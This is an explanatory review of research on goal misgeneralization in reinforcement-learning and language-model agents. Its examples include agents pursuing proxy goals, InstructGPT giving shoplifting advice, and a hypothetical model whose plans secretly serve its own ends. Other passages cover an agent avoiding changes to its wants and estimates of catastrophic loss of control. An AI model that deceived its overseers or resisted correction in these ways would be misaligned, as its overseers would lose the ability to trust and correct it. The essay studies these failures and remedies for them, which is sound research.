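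Ordinary shortcut learning is harder to separate from goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues cite a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. It answered "wolf" whenever there was snow. They also mention a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture. They suggest that both can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" and "detect rulers" as the unintended goals.

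Langosco and colleagues are more reluctant to extend the idea to classifiers. In reinforcement learning, knowing how the environment works can roughly be counted as a capability and knowing what to aim for as a goal. A classifier gives one answer per picture and takes no steps towards anything, so it is hard to say whether its capability or its goal has failed. The snow detector does nothing comparable to the route-finding that the maze agent still needed to reach the wrong corner.

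Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained system searches through options for the one that best meets an objective of its own, a possibility that worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. Shah and colleagues treat it as a type of goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues consider the two distinct because either can occur without the other. A network can go to the wrong place without any internal search. A system that does search might have the right objective but pursue it by unwelcome means, as when a forecaster makes its own predictions come true.

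### The shoplifting answer

Shah and colleagues' most awkward example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a full answer, which included choosing a quiet aisle, taking small items, switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3, the model it was built from, had responded to the same prompt with similar questions, including how to get away with murder.

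Shah and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If nearly all the questions were harmless, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same approval as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", and the shoplifting question would be a distinguishing situation.

Another possibility is that, during training, human labellers would have preferred the advice on stealing to a refusal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reproduces some of the instructions that labellers received for judging the finished model. "Helpful" meant following the user's intention and helping with the task. "Harmless" ruled out, among other things, loss of property. The advice is both helpful and harmful by those definitions, but during training the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first.

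Whether InstructGPT's harmful answers count as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would have, the training signal was right and the model generalized badly from it. Otherwise, the signal favoured the harmful answers, and the fault is reward misspecification. An InstructGPT author told Shah and colleagues that the ratings were probably noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and others opposing it. Shah and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear whether this is goal misgeneralization, and they list it only as a possible example.

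More information might not settle whether a language model pursued the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the reward is a rule in a program, and it applies the same way wherever the coin is. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other, so what they would have preferred depends on which labeller was asked. If nobody asked them to rank a refusal against advice on theft, there is also no actual feedback to check.

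InstructGPT learned from the labellers' rankings of answers only indirectly. OpenAI trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the rankings, and used its scores as the reward. Suppose every ranking the reward model learned from was right, but it scored the advice higher when the labellers would have chosen the refusal. InstructGPT's reward would then be wrong because the reward model misgeneralized, and the same answer would be an example of both failures.

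### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term "misgeneralization" covers two different problems and suits neither. Soares imagines an AI that tells jokes and buys people flowers in training. In the first problem, the AI cares about something close to happiness, and once it is powerful enough, it may lock everyone in a cell and supply them with opiates. In the second, the AI never cared about happiness, but had other desires, such as for energy and memory, that happened to combine to produce kind behavior under training conditions.

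Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" fits the second case especially badly. Evolution selected primates for passing on their genes, and some of them later invented condoms. They had no concept of genetic fitness guiding them, so they did not wrongly extend one to new circumstances.

Soares also worries that people who hear about a wrongly extended concept may conclude that a smarter AI would understand what was meant. It probably would, but understanding what people mean by happiness does not make a system pursue it.

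In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the "mis" means wrong by the programmer's standard, not the system's. A programmer whose code does Y when she wanted X says that it behaved incorrectly, without anyone taking her to mean that the code tried to do X. Another commenter thought the word still suggests a natural, correct way to generalize, and considered "malgeneralization" but noticed that it sounds like malice. A third defended the term because what misgeneralizes is the behavioural goal, the goal an observer uses to predict the system, regardless of what is inside it.

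Byrnes's reply is enough to justify using the word for the coin agent. But the hint is still misleading, as the flight example shows. No one set of weights is the natural way to continue from Alice's two bookings.

One of Langosco's co-authors objected to the first of Soares's two cases, arguing that if the reward is for making people happy and drugged prisoners count as happy, the AI is doing well on its training objective, so the problem is misspecification. The co-author also conceded that the paper's own definition is flawed, partly because it is questionable to extend a reward function beyond the situations it was written for. The definition depends on that extension, since without it there is no fact about whether test reward is low. Extending the reward is easy when it concerns a coin, but it is most of the difficulty in applying the definition to happiness or harmlessness.

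### One problem or two

Stuart Armstrong, who led the work on the ACE agent, argues that misgeneralization and misspecification are variations of a single problem, in which designers fail to convey what they meant. ACE gives this view some support because Armstrong and colleagues improved the coin agent by having a person choose between two candidate rewards, a choice that provides one bit of information about what the designers wanted.

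A defender of the distinction can reply that the two failures need different repairs. If the reward is wrong in situations the system has already met, more training on those situations makes the problem worse, and the designers have to change the reward. If the reward is right but too many goals fit it, they can keep the reward and add training situations where those goals lead to different behavior.

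Friedl and colleagues' theorems clarify the difference between a flawed training signal and a gap in its coverage. They consider a system trained to give answers that an evaluator will judge correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will tell the evaluator what it expects to hear. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor one capable system over another may produce either that kind of system or an honest one.

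Armstrong's description still holds at a higher level. Friedl and colleagues themselves count the objective, the choice of training data and the learning algorithm together as one "training strategy", and designers are responsible for all of it. But someone trying to fix a particular system needs to know which part to change, so the distinction is worth keeping wherever the facts support it, though they may not in the case of InstructGPT.

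### What attributing a goal adds

All three definitions let an observer attribute a goal to a system based on its behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can ever be an objective measurement. They mainly criticise a measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. For each attainable level of success at a goal, the measure uses the most random policy that reaches that level. The system counts as goal-directed to the extent that the most accurate of these policies predicts its behaviour.

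Rajcic and Søgaard try the measure on a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so the mouse's behavior doesn't show whether it wants cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is again optimal, and whether the mouse is "collecting" black holes depends on how the modeller set up the problem. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can become intractable. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their framework.

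Their more troubling objection is that any finite record of behaviour fits many goals of different precision. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Similarly, "move right", "reach the end of the level" and "reach a tall wall that faces left" all describe what the coin agent did. Making the wall permeable ruled out the last of these, but further experiments might keep ruling out goals without ever narrowing them to one.

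This weakens any claim about which goal the agent has, but it weakens the claim that the goal is not the coin much less.

Attributing a goal to an agent adds something to the extent that it correctly predicts behaviour that a record of past moves does not. In the maze, "it heads for the upper right-hand corner" predicts the agent's route through a layout nobody has tried. For the coin agent, a sceptic could say only that it runs right, without mentioning a goal, and lose little. A goal can also predict wrongly, as "it is heading for the wall" did when the agent ran through.

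The danger people associate with goal misgeneralization also depends on competence. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system capably pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that chose a bad order, it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

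A good fit to past behaviour is not enough to infer that a system with a wrong goal would find new ways to pursue it or resist correction. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a rule that some scientists recommend for such cases, that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The behavioural definitions don't break this rule, because they attribute no inner ability. For the same reason, satisfying one of them is not evidence that a system can plan around an obstacle it has never faced.

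## Why the game agents learned proxies

Researchers have offered three explanations for how training led the game agents to learn proxies. The first is that pursuing the proxy earned the same reward during training as pursuing the intended goal. The second is that learning favours some goals over others, perhaps because they are simpler. The third is that each reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing before the reward arrived. All three can be true at once, and cases where the proxy sometimes failed during training help show how much each explains.

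### Two goals, one reward

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer, and there must be a proxy goal for it to learn. Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real problems require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But even when both are met, an agent could still learn to seek the coin.

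In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent gets the same reward for seeking the coin as for running to the wall, however many levels it plays. This explains how an agent could learn the wrong goal, but as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it does not predict which goal an agent will learn. If nothing else were involved, some training runs should have produced agents that sought the coin. All ten of Langosco and colleagues' runs produced agents that tended to run past it, so something else favoured the proxy.

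In the colour-and-shape maze, the proxy an agent learned was closer to a matter of chance. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* describes 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line on a black background. When offered a red line and a green one, the agents split about evenly. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

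They also found a flaw in the original maze that could make an agent appear to prefer the gem to the line. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may have been unable to see the line. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the first agent they trained after correcting the flaw still preferred the gem.

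### Simpler goals come first

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. They suggest the second reason explains why one agent hoarded keys, since it came across keys more often than it opened chests.

In the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, Julian and Stefan, two participants in a summer school, argued that an agent may learn a proxy because it is simpler than the intended goal. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", so it should take fewer of the network's parameters to specify. The remaining parameters can then take almost any value, so many more settings of the network produce the simple goal. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface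 of possible settings, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface. They called this a guess and had no time to test it. One commenter thought the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, develop a theory that covers both simplicity and order. They measure a policy's complexity with a number λ, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings do equally well. Its regret G is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. For an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, leaving out smaller terms, the favoured policy is the one with the lowest value of

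nG + λ log n

The regret term grows faster than the simplicity term, so simplicity matters most early on and regret matters most later. Suppose a policy that finds the cheese has no regret, but its λ is 10 higher than that of a policy that goes to the corner. If going to the corner loses 0.1 of the reward on average, the learner favours the corner policy for about the first 650 episodes. If it loses 0.01, the learner favours the corner policy for about the first 9,100. If it loses nothing, as in a game where the cheese is always in the corner, the learner never switches to the cheese policy.

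Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

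The reward distinguished the corner from the cheese throughout this experiment, yet the agent learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a proxy even when the reward is unambiguous, and that stopping training early can leave it with that proxy. But the evidence comes from one simple environment, and the theory describes an idealized learner that ordinary training only resembles.

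Shah and colleagues saw a similar progression in a game where the agent earned a point for each tree it chopped. The more trees were standing, the faster new ones appeared. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 24% with six trees standing, 9% with one and one in a million with none. The agent learned to chop quickly, cleared the forest, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop mainly when at least seven trees were left. Until its first peak in reward, the agent had been too unskilled to deplete the forest, so chopping faster had always increased its reward. Its growing skill, rather than any change to the game by the designers, created the situation that distinguished chopping quickly from maximizing reward.

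### What each reward strengthens

A closer look at the learning rule suggests why the coin agent might run right without heading for anything. The basic form of the rule, which Elliott and colleagues use in their experiment, changes the network's parameters w in proportion to

Σ_t R_t ∇_w log π_w(a_t | o_t)

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t, a_t is the action it takes and R_t is the reward that follows. The term after R_t is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely after that observation. If the agent reaches the coin in 100 steps, the rule pushes up the probability of all 100 actions, many of which are moves to the right. PPO, the algorithm that trained the coin agent, also adjusts the probability of actions. The rule has no term for a coin or a wall, which would explain why the agent kept moving right after it passed through the end wall.

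Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand reinforcement learning when they assume trained agents will want reward. Suppose a person in a room with blue walls presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The robot has just been making decisions about trash, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. Few people would expect the robot to learn to value blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to value the button.

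Turner originally claimed in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022, he withdrew this as a general claim about these algorithms and wrote instead that reward shapes the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. The learning rule supports this correction, because it changes the parameters in whatever way most directly makes an action more likely, and that change need not strengthen the process that produced the action before. The original claim is therefore a rule of thumb, though Turner still thinks it is easier for training to build on what a network already does.

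Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that an agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for seeking reward. Steven Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may coincide early on, so an agent could come to want either or both, and one that wanted only task completion might later avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He would have made the weaker claim that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

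The coin agent's behaviour cannot settle this dispute, because its only input is a picture of the level. Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent is more informative, because its input includes its past reward, yet it kept following even a partner that chose a bad order. Its task is to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often showed the right order and then disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order for the rest of the episode. Because the partner disappeared, following alone was not enough for full reward, but it never led the agent to a wrong sphere.

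With the misleading partner, the agent kept collecting penalties. An agent that cared about reward could have seen the penalties and tried another order. This agent had that information but did not use it, as Turner's account predicts. However, following its partner had never brought penalties before, so the agent had had little chance to learn the right response.

The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was. This task did not reward following, but it trained the network to keep track of the partner, which probably made following easier to learn. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

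### When distinguishing situations are rare

Many proxies fail occasionally during training, and simple arithmetic shows why they can survive. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. A proxy policy that scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing ones has an average score of

(1 − α) · 1 + α · 0 = 1 − α

If α is 0.01, it earns 99% of the attainable reward. Its average loss is tiny, although on a distinguishing level it loses everything.

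Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this as a theorem. Training rarely finds the best policy in practice, so they assume it stops at one whose average score is within ε of the best. Let β be the share of levels after training that are distinguishing. Suppose that on every distinguishing level, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still score more than C below the best possible. Then, if α is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average score there.

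One proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to reduce that regret. A policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy loses at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could have picked, including the mix it meets after deployment. This guarantee does not depend on α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Suppose ε and α are both 0.02 and every level after deployment is distinguishing. Training on the average could then leave an agent that fails almost completely, while training for the worst case would leave one that loses at most 2%.

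The first theorem implies only that the proxy can persist, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the proxy much less common. Ignoring the coin in those levels would have reduced the reward by even less than 2%, because an agent running right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed about 41% of randomly placed coins, so the reduction would have been roughly 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%.

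Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how rare distinguishing levels can be before training fails. They built three small maze games and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. The last column of the table shows roughly how large α had to be for ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, to produce the intended goal.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
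|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy on the distinguishing levels. The tenfold difference between the games suggests that the frequency of distinguishing levels is not the only factor, and that some proxies are harder to train away than others.

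The researchers then tried two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Both keep a collection of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret, and train on those more often. The simpler method can only reuse levels that have already come up, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game with 1% distinguishing levels, every version learned the intended goal, while ordinary training failed. Both kinds of training used the same reward but differed in how often the agent practised on levels where the proxy failed, which is strong evidence that the rarity of those levels had helped to keep the proxy in place.

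The adversary needs a measure of the agent's regret on each level, which depends on the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. In more complicated environments, researchers usually can't calculate it, but they can substitute the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score by chance. Its estimated regret is therefore small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs to train on.

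Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that the agent is guaranteed to solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversaries did not reach this equilibrium when distinguishing levels were very rare. When the original mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

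Designers can use this method without knowing what the proxy is, but they must be able to generate levels where it fails, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The reward is easy to get right when the goal is cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these kinds of unusual cases.

### Too many shields

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the situation that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy arises late in an episode. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point each time it collides with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent should therefore collect shields while there are monsters and concentrate on apples once the monsters are gone.

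The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy all of them later in the episode. In the test, the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes.

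The agents trained on short episodes received points for apples and never for shields. An agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those episodes, because shields were nearly always useful. In the test, the agents' behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters, so it fits neither goal exactly.

### Cheese and corner in one network

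In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, examined this kind of mixture in the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, so an agent that went to the corner would often have missed it.

In new mazes, the same network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and tried to predict which way the agent would go. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model raised this to 82.4% using three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and corridor distances from the square where the routes split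 to the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away, so straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far the agent must walk. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's tendency to move towards it. The patterns were mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in other regions.

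About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, or grids of activity, follow the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, researchers replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

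The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a high value. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, as if the agent were still drawn towards the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the team did not find.

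These results make more sense if training built up several tendencies, each useful in some situations. Responding to visible cheese helped the agent get reward near the corner, and heading for the top right helped everywhere else. The results are harder to explain if several goals earn full reward in training and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Going to the corner does not earn full reward in this agent's training mazes, and a network that had learned to go to the cheese would still have done so in later mazes.

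Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. They looked for subtle features of the environment that might determine which goal an agent pursues, but often could not explain the choice. Mini and colleagues' model is also only partly successful, getting more than one maze in six wrong.

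### Two remedies as tests

If the coin agent failed only because the reward fitted two goals, then identifying the right goal should fix it. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent is a test of this, because a person chose between two candidate rewards for it. The algorithm could form both candidates, which confirms that the original rewards fitted either goal. It also means that an agent could have learned about the coin from the training data, although ordinary training had produced one that ignored it.

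The agent improved after the person chose the coin, which supports the ambiguity explanation. But the agent also got extra practice on levels with moved coins, so the choice of goal was not the only difference. Two of the five people who wrote the ACE paper, including Stuart Armstrong, work for Aligned AI, the company that developed the method. The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it generates its candidates.

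Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a coin agent ask a mentor for help when it was uncertain. The mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the first agent's next move whenever it asked. The researchers tested five ways of measuring uncertainty from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves, each in 1,000 levels.

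Help always improved the results, but the agent asked for it at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it met a coin halfway through the level, where an agent unsure whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level should have been uncertain. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures. A separate program for detecting unusual scenes did about as well as random asking, but its requests showed no connection with the coin either.

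Trinh and colleagues tested whether the information was missing by training two controllers, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call the mentor. The first received the picture of the level. It called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The second received only the coin agent's internal activity. It called 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges, where coins in these levels often were.

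Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, because the second controller did very well by watching for ledges and might have ignored a faint coin signal. Langosco and colleagues' agent also responded slightly to visible coins. The maze agent had to find cheese within a five-by-five area during training, and its network keeps track of cheese. The coin agent, by contrast, could earn every reward without noticing the coin, so it probably never learned enough about coins to be uncertain whether to go after one.

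## Language agents that receive their goals in words

The coin agent had to learn its goal from rewards, but the developers of a language-model agent can state its goal in a sentence. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that this largely removes the problem of goal misgeneralization.

### The argument, premise by premise

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a program that combines a large language model with files of ordinary sentences recording the agent's observations, goals and plans. The program gives the model the relevant sentences, prompts it for a plan and carries the plan out. In their main example, a simulated town called Smallville, each resident has a written backstory and a growing list of memories. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends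 the day persuading the neighbours to vote for him.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent gets its goal as a sentence, so it does not have to work the goal out from rewards.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in new situations as well as familiar ones.
3. The language model has enough common sense to turn the goal into a suitable plan for whatever situation the agent is in.
4. The stored goal controls what the agent does, because the program makes that sentence play the part of a desire.

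If all four hold, a distribution shift will change the agent's plans but not its goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent should avoid the error of the agent that hoarded keys, which treated a means as an end. A language agent that has the goal of opening chests, and the information that keys open them, should stop collecting keys once it has one for every chest, because a model such as GPT-4 can infer that a spare key is useless.

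They also consider features that always occur together, such as the colour and shape of the yellow line in the maze. A designer can tell a language agent which feature matters, even if the agent has never seen a line of another colour.

One advantage of stating a goal in words is that a single sentence can exclude many proxies, without a training situation in which each one fails. "Get the coin" rules out running to the wall even if the designers never thought of the wall, provided that the model already has the right concept of a coin.

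People can also state the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes an imperfectly stated goal as misspecification, whether it comes from a developer or a user. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect common sense to help with bad wording too. They cite a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. They argue that a language agent told to stack the bricks would not do this, because its model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

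Estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imply about a 10% chance that humans catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence if someone develops it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini roughly estimate that language agents could reduce this to about 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. These figures illustrate their argument rather than test it, and they also include the benefit of being able to read an agent's plans.

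### What the language model brings with it

The model that reads the stored goal might have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves its own ends. They think this is unlikely, because the model does not know that its answers drive an agent and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term scheme it would have to write the scheme into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

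The claim about what the model knows no longer holds up well, because developers now train models to be agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes work that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on long tasks with its tools, and warns that such training can overfit to the training environment. An agent built on such a model receives a goal in words, but it has also learned from rewards that may have fitted more than one goal, which weakens the first premise.

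Another objection concerns the model's reasoning. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt hinted at it, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried to reproduce the result. But an agent that reads emails or other people's code takes in a lot of text its designers did not write, and some of it will be biased.

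Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede most about unfamiliar situations. In one of their examples, a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with humans, finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that there is a real danger the agent would carry on mining, and that this could count as goal misgeneralization. They reply that a human might do the same, and that the agent would probably still give its reasons in readable sentences. A commenter on the forum version of their paper asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs. The commenter thought it would be too slow to wait for people to invent the concept and retrain the model. The meaning of a written goal is only as clear as the model's concepts allow, so the second premise is least secure in the most unfamiliar situations.

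Goldstein's later work is less optimistic about AI in general. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several challenges to the hope that alignment will keep humanity safe. One is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

### Gopher asks what 6 is

In 2022, Shah and colleagues found a language model that went wrong despite a clear description of its task. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt about a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt described the expressions as containing "zero or more unknown variables". The computer asks for the value of each unknown, then gives the answer. The prompt also included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns.

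The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. They measured how likely it was to continue with a question ("What's ...") or an answer ("The answer is ..."). Their chart shows that Gopher coped with one or three unknowns but tended to ask a needless question when there were none. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah and colleagues also printed three randomly sampled dialogues with no unknowns, and Gopher asked a needless question in all three.

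Gopher got the sum right each time, so this was not a failure of arithmetic. It did make arithmetic mistakes elsewhere. For 6 + u, it correctly asked for u, was told −4, and answered −4 instead of 2.

The ten examples fit at least three rules: ask about each unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask about each unknown but always ask at least one question. Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out the second. The description favours the first, since it allows for expressions with no unknowns, but none of the examples shows how to handle such an expression. The examples were therefore ambiguous, and Gopher followed a rule that fitted them but not the description.

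Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, treating the examples as the training data. But the examples did not change Gopher's parameters, and Gopher received no reward for asking questions, so "misreading of the prompt" is a more natural description. This behavior weakens the premise that a written goal has a clear meaning in new situations, because a model may take the goal's meaning from the accompanying examples.

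Gopher's behavior is only limited evidence against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, since they had more capable models in mind. Gopher had learned to continue text rather than to follow instructions, and ten dialogues that all begin with a question strongly suggest that the next one will too.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that comes close to testing the prediction about spare keys. The researchers prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach the goal square in grids written out as text, using as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid at every step and chose one move at a time.

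The researchers used three layouts with keys. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent needed the key. The second had a key but no door. The third had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers compared this layout with the same grid without the key. They ran the agent about 100 times in each condition.

| Layout | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
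|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The agent handled the useful key perfectly but did not always ignore the useless one. With no door, 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key, compared with around half expected by chance. However, about 97% of its moves were right, so wrong moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. There was also no keyless version of this layout for comparison, and in some of the 17% of runs the key may have been on the agent's way.

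The grid with two routes is better evidence that the key attracted the agent, because an agent indifferent to the key might take each route about half the time. But Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent. Picking up the key also had no drawback there. With so few runs, the four-point difference in success could easily be due to chance.

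Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always suppress this association. The prompt may also have contributed. It includes a section on keys and doors, a rule marked as important that the agent must have the key before opening a door, and a note at each step on whether the agent is carrying a key. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, or removing that section, would help distinguish the two explanations.

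Some of the agent's wrong moves may have come from mistakes about the grid's layout. Using ordinary grids without keys, the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct how the model represented the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. The reconstruction had no category for keys, so it can't show whether the same was true of moves towards a key.

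This case is best described as distraction. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17%, so it was not competently pursuing keys. If the researchers' conjecture is right, the distraction shares a source with goal misgeneralization, since keys matter in most games that people write about but not in this one. The result mainly weakens the premise that the stored goal controls what the agent does. It also slightly weakens the claim that language agents can tell means from ends, because this agent sometimes picked up a key when there was nothing to use it for.

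The prompt also begins with the statement that the model is controlling an agent, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that a model would not have this information.

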